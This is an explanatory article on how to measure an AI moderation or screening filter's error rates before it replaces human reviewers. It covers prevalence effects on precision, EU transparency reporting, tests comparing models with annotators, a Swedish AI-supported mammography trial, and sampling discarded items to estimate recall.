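# Measuring whether an AI filter can be trusted before it replaces human review

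## What an AI filter does and how its errors are counted

An AI filter is a classifier that either flags or passes each item in a stream. The stream can be almost anything that arrives faster than people can read it. A social network screens comments for abuse, and a law firm screens a client's documents for those relevant to a lawsuit. Conferences can also screen submissions, and software companies reports of security holes. A target item is one the organisation wants the filter to find, such as a rule-breaking comment or a relevant document.

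An organisation may first use the filter to assist human reviewers and later let it act alone. While reviewers read the same items, they catch some of the filter's mistakes. Once they stop, its mistakes go uncorrected and mostly unnoticed. The organisation should therefore measure how often the filter is wrong, and in which direction, before it removes the reviewers.

### The path of one item

When someone posts a comment on a large platform, for example, the filter computes a score, typically between 0 and 1, for how likely the comment is to break a rule. If the score is above the threshold the operator has chosen, the filter flags the comment. The platform then removes the comment, shows it to fewer people, labels it or suspends the author's account. The author can appeal, and a second review upholds or reverses the decision.

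The scoring step often has several layers. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes large platforms where running a large language model over every post is too slow and expensive. Small, fast classifiers handle most posts there, and the large model handles ambiguous ones, such as sarcasm or harassment that depends on context. Human reviewers take flagged items, sometimes with a language model summarising long threads. Measuring such a filter means measuring the whole chain, because a comment that the small classifier passes never reaches the large model.

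Appeals provide uneven information about a filter's errors. People whose comments are removed have a reason to complain, but nobody complains about an abusive comment that nobody noticed. Even appealed removals aren't a random sample of all removals, because people choose whether to appeal. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) cites European Commission figures showing roughly 165 million internal appeals against platforms' moderation decisions over two years, with about 30% ending in reversal. That percentage covers only appealed decisions, so it doesn't show that 30% of all decisions were wrong. The number of reversals is a minimum count of wrong decisions, provided platforms made them to correct errors and not as goodwill gestures or in response to new evidence.

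Davy's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* shows the limits of such counts for an outsider. In late 2024, Meta's actions against adult nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in one quarter, to 66.6 million. Appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. Some of the extra removals were presumably mistakes, but no one can tell how many from the published numbers alone. Someone would have to review a sample of the removed posts.

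### How much the filter decides

Operators give filters very different amounts of authority. A filter has the least when it only ranks the queue and people still decide every case, starting from the top. If the reviewers finish the queue, a bad score mainly delays a case. If they only ever get through the first tenth, the remaining cases go unreviewed because of their rank, which in effect determines their outcome.

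An operator who wants to save more labour can set two thresholds. The filter acts alone on cases that score above the upper one and passes those below the lower one, so people read only the doubtful cases in between. The operator therefore can't learn from their reviews how often the filter is wrong about the other cases, which are usually most of the stream.

With one threshold and no reviewers, the filter decides every item. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, who work at Meta, treat this as the normal situation. They describe automated systems that decide essentially every item within a defined scope, unless the law requires a human, and staff who now sample and measure cases instead of deciding them.

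Public records give only a rough picture of how much each platform automates moderation. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) analysed 630 million records of individual moderation actions that eight platforms filed with the European Union for the second half of 2025. TikTok recorded most of its moderation as fully automated. X recorded almost all of its decisions as manual, but this is somewhat doubtful because it acted almost instantly on items it had marked as non-automated. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automation in their summary reports but classified none of their individual actions as fully automated.

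### The four outcomes

Whatever authority the filter has, each of its decisions lands in one of four cells.

| | Target item | Not a target item |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
| Passed | false negative (FN), a miss | true negative (TN) |

Assigning an item to a column requires a reference label, which is a judgement the tester treats as the right answer. It usually comes from a person applying written rules. "Wrong" in this table means wrong by those rules, so a filter can have no errors even if the policy it follows is badly drafted.

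The tester also has to say which items are the targets, because what each cell counts depends on the task. In moderation, a false positive is a legitimate comment that the platform removed. In document review, it is an irrelevant document that a lawyer reads unnecessarily, and the more serious error is a miss, a relevant document that the filter fails to flag.

Four measures come out of the table:

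- Precision is the share of flagged items that are target items, TP / (TP + FP).
- Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of target items that the filter flags, TP / (TP + FN).
- The false positive rate is the share of non-target items that the filter wrongly flags, FP / (FP + TN). Specificity is one minus this rate.
- Prevalence is the share of the whole stream that consists of target items, (TP + FN) divided by all items.

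Recall and the false positive rate each use counts from only one column of the table, so they do not depend on how common target items are (their prevalence), as long as the kinds of items within each column stay the same. Precision uses counts from both columns, so it depends heavily on prevalence.

Raising the threshold makes the filter select fewer items, which usually raises precision and lowers recall. Lowering it does the reverse. A single pair of precision and recall values therefore describes the filter at only one threshold. Where to set the threshold depends on how serious a false positive is compared with a false negative.

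### Why rare targets change everything

Suppose a filter screens 100,000 items a day, of which 1% are target items, with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 900 of the 1,000 target items and 990 of the 99,000 other items. Only 900 of its 1,890 flags are correct, so its precision is 48%, even though its recall is high and its false positive rate is low.

Now let target items become ten times rarer and leave the filter alone.

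| Per 100,000 items | Prevalence 1% | Prevalence 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Target items | 1,000 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 900 | 90 |
| Misses | 100 | 10 |
| Wrong flags | 990 | 999 |
| Precision | 48% | 8% |
| Accuracy | 98.9% | 99.0% |
| Accuracy of a filter that passes everything | 99.0% | 99.9% |

Eleven out of twelve flags are now wrong, although the filter is exactly as good as before at telling the two sorts of item apart. The general formula is

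precision = (prevalence × recall) / (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate).

When target items are rare, false positives far outnumber true positives. To reach 90% precision at a prevalence of 0.1% and the same recall, this filter would need a false positive rate of about 0.01%, one hundredth of its current rate.

The last two rows of the table concern accuracy in its literal sense, the share of all decisions that are correct. At 1% prevalence, a filter that passes all 100,000 items finds no targets but is still 99% accurate, because 99,000 of the items are not targets. The filter that finds nine in ten targets is slightly less accurate, because its 990 wrong flags outnumber the 900 targets it finds.

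The same thing happens with real data. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, built a simple filter from ten keywords and ran it over about 1.7 million comments from news sites, of which human annotators had judged 5.9% toxic. The filter's accuracy was nearly 95%, but passing every comment would have scored 94.1%. Its precision was 58% and its recall was 33%, so it missed two thirds of the toxic comments.

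### "Accuracy" in European law

The word "accuracy" has legal consequences because it appears in the European Union's Digital Services Act. The Act, which regulates online platforms, requires them to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation, but it does not define accuracy. Very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must break the indicators down by official language.

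Wei and colleagues argue that the legislator cannot have meant the literal sense. A platform that can choose its own metric and test data can pick the combination that makes its filter look best, and the example of the filter that passes everything shows how good a filter can be made to look. They look for guidance in the EU's AI Act, which also uses the term "accuracy". The expert guidelines behind that law include a footnote warning that accuracy might not be the most appropriate metric for a given application.

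They argue for precision and recall on the basis of fundamental rights. If the filter removes illegal speech, each false positive interferes with somebody's freedom of expression, and each miss leaves up content, such as hate speech, that the law is supposed to protect people from. Precision and recall measure these two errors separately. A single summary figure, such as accuracy or the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), does not show whether a platform removes too much or too little.

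This was a scholarly reading of the Act, and when Wei and colleagues wrote, the Commission's draft reporting template had fields only for an "accuracy rate" and an "error rate". The final template, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024), comes close to their position. It has separate rows for accuracy, precision and recall. Platforms must report the figures for each classifier and explain and justify each indicator in a context column. Very large platforms first had to use the template for the second half of 2025.

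The regulation still gives no formula for any of the three, and it does not specify who supplies the reference labels or which items belong in the test. The instructions also specify "accuracy, precision and recall for automatically removed content", which makes little sense for recall. Misses are by definition content that the filter did not remove, so a platform that followed this wording literally would always report a recall of 100%.

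Agarwal and colleagues point to another gap in the rules, which let a platform compute accuracy from complaints, as the share of decisions that were not overturned. This figure improves whenever the platform grants fewer appeals. They contrast it with precision estimated from a fresh review of sampled decisions. That estimate costs more, but complaint records can at least contradict it.

The first reports under the new template suggest that the gaps matter. Trujillo and colleagues collected the overall figures, shown in the first three columns of numbers below. The last column follows from the other three by algebra. If accuracy, precision and recall all describe one set of items, then

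prevalence = (1 − accuracy) / [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) / precision].

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied prevalence in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 | 1.1% |
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | about 1% or less |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | below 2% |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | about 74% |
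| X | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 | about 75% |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | about 96% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | impossible (over 100%) |

In YouTube's row, accuracy is 98.9% but recall is 0.15%. At the implied prevalence, a filter that passed everything would have had the same accuracy to within a hundredth of a percentage point. The low recall may reflect an unusual choice of what to count, so it does not establish that YouTube's moderation is ineffective. The company reported a recall of 99.96% for its advertising filter.

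The implied prevalences near the bottom of the table are stranger. TikTok's is 96%, which is implausibly high as the share of all posts that break its rules, so its figures probably come from a set of items that were almost all violations. *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, a trade-press article from Mobile Marketing Reads, supports this reading. It reports TikTok's statement that automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without prior human review, and that 97.6% of those decisions later proved correct. These percentages match TikTok's recall and precision. If "violating content" here means content that TikTok eventually took down, then 93.8% is the share of removals made by automated systems, and a post that both the systems and the moderators missed would not be counted.

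Snapchat's three numbers cannot all describe the same items, because no combination of outcomes produces them. There may be an innocent explanation. For instance, the company may have averaged each measure over several classifiers, and averaging could distort the other rows too. Either way, readers cannot conclude from the recall column that Snapchat's filter finds more than Facebook's.

Only Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X broke their figures down by language, and X covered just 7 of the 24 official languages. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube broke theirs down by country instead.

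Davy calls the accuracy disclosures made so far essentially meaningless. That seems about right as a description of what an outsider can learn from most of the published numbers, but it is harsh on the template, which names the right quantities for automated moderation.

### What a test must settle before the reviewers leave

An organisation testing its own filter can avoid most of these problems because it can choose the sample and the labels and record both. The test has to establish how often the filter is wrong now, how often it is wrong when senders try to get past it, and how long those error rates will hold.

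The current error rates must be measured on the stream the filter will screen. They must include recall, which is hard to measure because the misses are among passed items that nobody normally reads again. Prevalence should be reported too, because without it nobody can work out how many of the day's flags will be wrong. It also helps to set acceptable rates before anyone sees the results, because without a target, no result counts as a failure. Agarwal and colleagues note that European law requires platforms to disclose their error rates but not to commit to a target in advance.

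An ordinary sample can't measure a filter's error rates under attack, because it contains only what senders did before they had a reason to adapt. The ten-keyword filter found a third of the toxic comments in an archive whose commenters were not trying to evade it. Anyone who learned the ten words could avoid them, and recall would fall without any change to the filter. It is harder for attackers to work out what a more capable filter catches, but Kath and colleagues observe that the language models that help defenders also let attackers produce unique, personalised abuse in bulk.

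The AI Act requires the high-risk systems it covers to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". A test before launch cannot establish that by itself, because rules change, vendors update models, and the stream shifts with the news. Even a change in prevalence alone can make the test result out of date. In the worked example, it cut the filter's precision from 48% to 8%, while recall and the false positive rate stayed at their tested values.

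## Comparing the filter with the people it would replace

An organisation that wants to know how often its filter is wrong usually starts by comparing it with its human reviewers, because their decisions are already on file. If the tester treats those decisions as correct, every disagreement counts as an error by the filter, even when the reviewer was wrong. The organisation is choosing between the two, so the tester needs a standard that can show errors by either.

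### Where reference labels come from

The cheapest reference label is the decision of the reviewer who handled the item, which reflects that person's mistakes and interpretation of the rules. A majority decision of three or more people costs more but removes some of the mistakes. Adjudication, in which experts study an item and settle on an answer, costs the most. The experts should preferably not know what the filter or the earlier reviewers decided, because an expert who knows that the filter flagged a comment may look harder for a reason to agree.

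Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, recommend using experts wherever possible, but assume that most researchers can't get an expert consensus and will approximate it with several people's labels. Some testers get the labels from another language model, which is risky if that model is related to the filter.

Errors in the reference labels limit the score that even a perfect filter can reach. Take the earlier example of 100,000 items with 1,000 targets, and suppose that a reviewer errs as often as the filter did there, labelling 900 real targets and 990 other items as targets. A filter that never errs flags exactly the 1,000 real ones. Scored against this reviewer, it has a precision of 90% and a recall of only 48%, because it "misses" 990 items that were never targets. (In other designs, reviewer errors make recall look too high.)

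If the labels come from the majority vote of three such reviewers, they contain 972 real targets and about 30 wrong ones, and the perfect filter scores 97% on both measures. That improvement depends on the reviewers making mistakes independently. If they all misread the same sarcastic comments, the majority vote will be wrong on those comments too.

Real labellers disagree a good deal. In five datasets that Calderon and colleagues used, two annotators (people who label data for research) gave the same label between 33% and 86% of the time. The low figure comes from a task with 16 possible labels, the high one from judging sentiment in restaurant reviews. Raw percentages are hard to compare, because people also agree by chance, especially when one label is very common. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

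alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

Alpha measures agreement among raters, where 1 is perfect agreement and about 0 is no better than chance. In *ALTRA-TEST*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) found an alpha of 0.53 among people rating the severity of hate speech and 0.20 among people rating the safety of chatbot conversations. They also note that individual annotators often disagree with the majority. A filter that matches the majority label 80% of the time may therefore be doing badly or very well, depending on how often a person would match that label.

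Taking the majority label also discards the judgments of annotators who notice something the others miss. Calderon and colleagues note that often only one annotator, frequently from an underrepresented group, recognises the offensive content in hate speech. Omar and colleagues looked for this problem in the chatbot-safety data, which 123 people had labelled. Four models passed their test against the whole pool, but only one, Gemma-3-12B, also passed within each of 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx raters. These failures were narrow, and running 13 tests per model makes a chance failure more likely, so they are weak evidence about any one group. They do show that a pooled result can hide a difference between groups.

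### Shared mistakes and correct disagreements

When a filter is scored by its agreement with human reviewers, the reviewers' mistakes distort the score. Suppose a platform's reviewers routinely remove comments in which people quote abuse they have received. A filter trained on those decisions will probably remove them too, and the comparison will count each wrongful removal as a success. If the filter recognises a new coded insult that most reviewers don't know, the comparison will record a false positive each time the filter flags the insult and they pass it.

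Omar and colleagues measured this in a simulation. They generated items with known true labels and gave the simulated people a tendency to make the same mistake on the same item. Models that were more accurate than the people passed the test in 100% of runs if they shared that tendency, but in only 91% if they didn't, so the test slightly penalised models for avoiding a common error. Omar and colleagues say the test can't detect errors that a model shares with the annotators. Meta's claim that its systems make errors less often than people likewise depends on who decided what counted as an error.

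### The Alternative Annotator Test

An agreement score alone doesn't settle whether a filter should replace human reviewers, because there is no general rule for how high the score must be. Calderon and colleagues' test measures whether a model represents a group of people at least as well as one member of that group does. At least three people and the model label the same random sample, usually 50 to 100 items. This procedure can be applied to a filter.

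1. The tester sets one reviewer aside, say Anna.
2. For each item, the tester computes the share of the remaining reviewers who agree with the filter, and the share who agree with Anna.
3. The tester finds the proportion of items on which the filter's share is at least as high as Anna's, and the proportion on which hers is at least as high as the filter's. Ties count for both.
4. The tester subtracts an allowance, ε, from Anna's proportion, because her labour costs more. A one-sided paired t-test then checks whether the filter's proportion is higher than what remains.
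5. The tester repeats this for every reviewer and corrects for the number of tests, so that on average at most 5% of the filter's wins are false. The filter passes if it wins against at least half of the reviewers.

The size of the allowance can change the result. Suppose that on 100 items the filter is closer to the other reviewers than Anna is on 6, Anna is closer on 12, and they tie on 82. Ties count for both, so the filter's proportion is 0.88 and Anna's is 0.94. With an allowance of 0.2, the filter wins (p < 0.001), although it did worse than Anna twice as often as it did better. With an allowance of 0.1, it does not win (p ≈ 0.17).

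Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. In their experiments, almost every model passed on almost every dataset once the allowance exceeded 0.3, and almost none passed below 0.05. They justify the larger allowance for experts by the cost of expert labour. A filter that replaces experts may instead need a smaller allowance, because organisations often hire experts where mistakes have serious consequences. Calderon and colleagues list the consequences of mistakes among the reasons for choosing a value, and they set the allowance to zero when the question is whether a model outperforms people. An organisation about to remove its reviewers should at least report the result at zero too.

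They tried six models on ten datasets. The table shows which models passed when the prompt contained no worked examples.

| Task | Annotators | Allowance | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between two words | 8 crowd workers | 0.1 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o |
| Emotional support for queer teenagers | 4 experts | 0.2 | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini |
| Better of two chatbot conversations | 3 experts | 0.2 | none |
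| Framing of climate articles | 4 trained annotators | 0.15 | all except Mistral 7B |
| Sentiment in restaurant reviews | 10 crowd workers | 0.1 | all except Mistral 7B |
| Quality of summaries | 3 experts | 0.2 | none |
| Quality of prompts | 13 trained annotators | 0.15 | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini |
| Star rating of restaurant reviews | 10 crowd workers | 0.1 | all six |
| Features of skin lesions (images) | 6 trained annotators | 0.15 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o mini |
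| Descriptions of abstract shapes (images) | 50 crowd workers | 0.1 | Gemini 1.5 Flash |

The sixth model, Llama 3.1, could not process images, and neither could Mistral, so only four models took the two image tasks. In total, the models passed 25 of 56 tests. Adding four labelled examples to the prompt let two models pass on the summaries as well. These models are now old, and current ones would presumably do better, but results probably still vary as much between tasks, and even within one. On the skin lesions, every model that took the task passed on colour features, but the models struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. A moderation filter could likewise pass overall and fail on harassment, so it makes sense to test each rule separately.

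### AltRA-Test

The Alternative Annotator Test requires the same people to label many of the same items. This rarely happens in review queues, where each item goes to whoever is free. AltRA-Test, which Omar and colleagues published in November 2026, removes that requirement. It needs at least three human labels per item, but they can come from different people for each item, and the tester doesn't need to know who gave which label.

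The method is a bootstrap, which resamples the data many times to see how much the result varies by chance. From a set of, say, 200 items, the computer draws 200 with replacement, so some items appear more than once and others not at all. It picks three human labels for each drawn item to form the human panel, then replaces one of the three, chosen at random, with the model's label to form a mixed panel. It computes Krippendorff's alpha for both panels and repeats the whole process several hundred times.

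If the model is a good substitute, members of the mixed panel should agree with each other about as well as members of the human panel do. AltRA-Test applies a non-inferiority criterion, which requires evidence that the model is not worse than people by more than a margin fixed in advance. With a small sample, the model will usually fail this test because a loss larger than the margin remains possible, whereas an ordinary significance test may find no difference and so seem to support the replacement.

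For panels of three, the margin is 10% of the human disagreement:

margin = 0.1 × (1 − alpha of the human panel).

If the human alpha is 0.70, the margin is 0.03, so the mixed panel's alpha may fall to 0.67. The model passes if the mixed panel's alpha stays within the margin in at least 95% of the draws. Because the margin grows with disagreement, the test becomes meaningless when people hardly agree. In simulations, a model that gave random labels never passed when human alpha was above 0.1, but passed in 62% to 92% of runs when human alpha was below 0.05. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2.

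They ran it with 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a prompt that had the models reason before answering, 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset passed, or 35%. The figure rises to 47% if each model uses the prompt that suited it best. But choosing among up to five prompts on the same items gives a model several chances to pass, so the lower figure is the safer guide. The dataset mattered more than the model. Every model passed on restaurant ratings, and none passed on hate speech severity.

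On the hate speech dataset, alpha was 0.50 with Gemini 3.1 Pro in the panel and 0.53 for people alone. That drop is smaller than the margin of about 0.05, so the model probably failed because 300 items left too much uncertainty. Failing this test can mean that the model is worse than people or only that no one has yet shown that it isn't. On another dataset close to moderation, which contains severity ratings for abuse in conversations with AI systems, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna passed narrowly with their best prompts.

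One image dataset had known answers, so the test could be checked against them. People were right about 94% of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works where people are mostly right, but weaker evidence that it works for moderation, where nobody has a set of correct answers to check against.

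The two tests also gave different verdicts in 26 of 94 cases on datasets that suited both. On a set of texts labelled for irony, nine models passed AltRA-Test and none passed the older test. Without true labels, no one can tell which test was right, so an organisation should choose its test and its margin before it sees any results.

### What a hundred items can't show

Omar and colleagues found that about 100 items are often enough for this comparison. Among models that passed with 300 items, the typical model needed 111 to pass. In simulations with four possible labels and 100 items, models that were truly better than people passed 88% of the time, while worse models passed less than 5% of the time.

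A filter has only two labels, flag and pass, and tasks with so few labels need more data. In the two-label simulations, better models passed the test only 82% of the time, even with 200 items.

Rare target items cause a more serious problem. Suppose there are 100 items with one target, three reviewers who label everything correctly, and a filter that never flags anything. In the Alternative Annotator Test, the filter ties with each reviewer on 99 items and loses on one. Its proportion of wins and ties is 0.99, against 1.00 for each reviewer, so with an allowance of 0.1 it passes easily without finding the target. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a model giving every summary the top score would pass on one part of the summary dataset, where 89% of the majority labels were the top score.

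To correct this, they weight each item by the rarity of its majority label, so that targets and non-targets count equally overall. The empty filter then no longer gets a high score, but weighting can't supply missing information. With one target in 100 items, their formula gives an effective sample size of about four.

AltRA-Test is less vulnerable because alpha corrects for chance agreement. In the simulations, a model that always gave the most common label passed only when human agreement was near zero, and even then in at most 32% of runs. But the sample still has to contain targets. At a prevalence of 1%, a random sample of 100 items contains none 37% of the time, and at 0.1% it contains none 90% of the time. Even if a sample contains ten targets and the filter flags them all, the tester can be 95% confident only that its recall is above 74%.

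Passing a test on 100 items is therefore mostly evidence about the common items. It can justify using a model to label research data in which every label is reasonably frequent. But for a filter that must find one item in a thousand, the test barely measures the most important error rate.

### The Swedish mammography trial

In some fields, later events reveal which items were targets, so the tester doesn't have to rely on reviewers' opinions. In breast cancer screening, for example, a tumour that radiologists miss may cause symptoms before the next screening, and doctors then diagnose it as an interval cancer. Counting these cancers helps check for misses without depending on whether two readers of the same image agree.

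*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to standard or AI-supported screening. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI-supported group, an AI system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*.

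The table combines the results of Gommers and colleagues with the raw counts in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

| | With AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers within two years | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
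| Recall (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, with a non-inferiority margin of 20%. The rate with AI support was 0.88 times the control rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Since 1.18 is below 1.20, the AI-supported method narrowly passed. ecancer describes the result as a 12% reduction in interval cancers, but the confidence interval also includes an increase of up to 18%. The trial showed that AI-supported screening was not much worse on this measure, but did not establish that it was better.

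The rise in recall was statistically significant, but it is harder to interpret than it looks. Radiologists with AI support found 76 more cancers at screening, but their group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of tumours. Without AI support, most of the additional cancers would therefore presumably have been diagnosed more than two years later, or perhaps never. Finding any of them raises recall, but only finding those that would have been diagnosed within the two years lowers the interval cancer rate. Kristina Lång, the lead author, wants studies of later screening rounds to clarify the long-term benefits and risks.

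Interval cancers are also an imperfect count of misses, because some grow so fast that they weren't there at the time of screening and others are invisible on a mammogram (*AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*). In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (2021), Lång, Hofvind and colleagues had two experienced radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 429 women with interval cancers to separate unavoidable cancers from real oversights. The radiologists agreed on whether each image showed an overlooked cancer, minimal signs or nothing. This expert adjudication covered only cases already known to be cancers, and hindsight can make faint signs look obvious. A randomised trial needs less of this sorting, because unavoidable interval cancers should be about equally common in both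 groups.

Follow-up took much longer than an agreement test would have. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, which found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.1 without. ecancer dates the interim results to 2023 and reports that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. The researchers therefore knew early that detection hadn't dropped and that the method saved labour, but the results on missed cancers didn't appear until January 2026.

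The trial also didn't test removing human reviewers entirely. At least one radiologist read each mammogram, and Gommers told ecancer that the study "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI". The evidence supports going from two readers to one for most mammograms, but it doesn't show what would happen with none.

### Which streams have later outcomes

The trial could count misses because many overlooked tumours eventually cause symptoms, and doctors can then confirm the diagnosis. A later outcome can test a filter if it appears regardless of what the filter decided and doesn't depend on the opinion of the people being compared with it. It also has to arrive before the filter and the stream have changed too much for the result to matter.

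A filter's mistakes are probably easiest to detect when it screens vulnerability reports. If it discards a report of a real security hole, another researcher may report the same hole later, or an attacker may exploit it. Engineers can also try to reproduce the flaw straight away, which gives a better reference label than a vote among reviewers. But many holes stay undiscovered for years, so the lack of a later report doesn't prove the filter was right.

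A rejected conference paper may appear elsewhere and become influential, but that takes years, and the rejection itself can affect what happens to the paper. Citations also don't measure whether the paper met the conference's standards. In legal document review, a relevant document that the filter misses usually stays in the client's archive, where the other side doesn't know to look for it. Occasionally a witness or another company produces a copy, but this happens too haphazardly to provide an error rate.

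Later events can settle only some social media moderation decisions. Victims of a scam may complain to their bank, and a fake account may later send spam. But whether a comment is hateful under the platform's rules is a judgement that no later event will settle. User reports are a poor substitute, because they depend on who saw the comment. If the platform removes it at once, hardly anyone can report it, and the platform never learns how users would have reacted.

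A platform can still randomly assign some incoming posts to the filter and others to reviewers, then have experts judge a sample from each group without knowing who or what made the decision. This would reveal mistakes by both the filter and the reviewers, except those the experts also make. The sample would need to be large where targets are rare. The Swedish trial followed more than 100,000 women and observed 175 interval cancers.

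## Estimating what the filter misses

Because nobody normally rereads the items a filter passes, its recall stays unknown until someone checks them. People's impressions of recall are a poor substitute for checking. *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* (O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues, 2024) describes a 1985 study by Blair and Maron in which experienced searchers tried to find 75% of the relevant documents in a collection. They stopped when they believed they had reached that goal, but they had found 20%.

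### Sampling the discard pile

The usual remedy is to draw a random sample from the discard pile, which is everything the filter passed, and have people label it. The share of target items in the discard pile is the elusion rate, and the sample provides an estimate of it. Two steps then lead to recall:

estimated misses = size of the discard pile × elusion rate

recall = correct flags / (correct flags + estimated misses)

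In the earlier example of 100,000 items, 900 of the filter's 1,890 flags are correct, and the discard pile of 98,110 items contains 100 misses. The elusion rate is therefore 0.10% and recall is 90%. The recall formula uses only the correct flags, so a tester who used all 1,890 by mistake would get 95%.

An elusion rate is easy to misread on its own because it is small whenever targets are rare. In this stream, even the filter that passes everything would have an elusion rate of only 1%, the same as the prevalence.

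### How many items the sample needs

Suppose the organisation samples 300 items from the discard pile and finds no misses. The pile may still contain some that the sample left out by chance. If the true elusion rate is p, the chance that n random items contain no target is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 clean items, the tester can be 95% confident only that the elusion rate is below about 1%.

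One per cent of 98,110 is 981 misses, so with 900 correct flags, recall could be as low as 900 / 1,881, or 48%. A sample of 300 can also fail to reveal less extreme failures. If recall were 70% with the same 900 correct flags, the sample would contain no misses about 31% of the time.

Larger samples help, though less than their size suggests. O'Halloran and colleagues give 2,395 documents as a typical sample in legal work, chosen for a margin of error of 2.5 percentage points, though the standard formula gives a margin closer to 2. This margin applies to the elusion rate, not to recall. If a sample of this size from the example's discard pile contains two misses, the best estimate is 82 misses in the whole pile and a recall of 92%, but the 95% interval for recall runs from 75% to 99%. One more or one fewer miss in the sample would shift the recall estimate by about four points.

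The tester can also sample the whole stream and check what share of the targets the filter flagged. Only the targets in the sample count towards this estimate, and its margin of error at 95% confidence is

margin = 1.96 × √(recall × (1 − recall) / number of targets in the sample).

A tester who assumes nothing about recall needs about 385 targets for a margin of five points, because the formula gives the widest margin when recall is 50%. At a prevalence of 1%, finding 385 targets means labelling about 38,500 random items. O'Halloran and colleagues assume that a legal reviewer reads about 300 documents a day, so one person would need more than 125 working days. If recall is near 90%, 139 targets are enough, which means labelling about 13,900 items. At a prevalence of 0.1%, both item counts would be ten times larger.

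### Sampling some groups more heavily

The tester would learn very little from most of those 38,500 items, because 99% of them are not targets. Stratified sampling reduces the waste. The tester divides the stream into groups, samples each separately, multiplies the share of targets in each sample by the size of its group, and adds up the results.

The flagged items are an obvious group to sample separately. In the example, nearly half of them are targets, so labelling 500 of the 1,890 gives their precision to within about four percentage points. The tester can then label the rest of the sample from the discard pile, grouped by score because items just below the threshold are more likely to be misses.

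Suppose the discard pile contains 100 misses, with 80 among the 5,000 items that scored just below the threshold and 20 among the other 93,110. A simple random sample of 2,000 items from the whole pile estimates the number of misses with a standard error of about 70, which is nearly useless when the true number is 100. Sampling 1,000 items from each group instead lowers the standard error to about 47. A simple random sample would have to be more than twice as large to get the same precision.

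The large, low-scoring group causes most of the remaining uncertainty. If the tester finds no misses in 1,000 items from it, the group could still contain up to about 280 misses, by the rule of three. Even if the tester knew all the other counts exactly, recall could be anywhere from 71% to 92%. Stratifying by score therefore helps least with targets that the filter scores very low, such as a new coded insult absent from its training data.

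### When people reject items too

Lawyers have argued about discard-pile samples for more than a decade, and much of the public evidence comes from their field. In a large lawsuit, each side has to search its own files and hand over the documents relevant to the other side's requests. Many use a method called continuous active learning:

1. Software scores each document for how likely it is to be relevant.
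2. Human reviewers read the highest-scoring documents and mark each one relevant or not relevant.
3. The software learns from those decisions and rescores the remaining documents.
4. The reviewers stop when they find few relevant documents, for example fewer than 5% in three batches running.
5. Nobody reads the rest.

The software may never show a relevant document to a reviewer, or a reviewer may read it and wrongly mark it not relevant. An elusion sample normally covers only the unread documents, so it can't find the second kind of miss.

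*The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, published by ACEDS, a professional association for legal document specialists, uses a hypothetical review of five million documents to show how much this can matter.

| | Marked relevant | Marked not relevant | Never read | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Sampled | 500 | 500 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Relevant in the sample | 450 (90%) | 200 (40%) | 40 (2%) | 690 |
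| Estimated relevant documents | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 | 605,000 |

(The article's table misprints the last total as 530,000, but its calculation uses the correct figure.)

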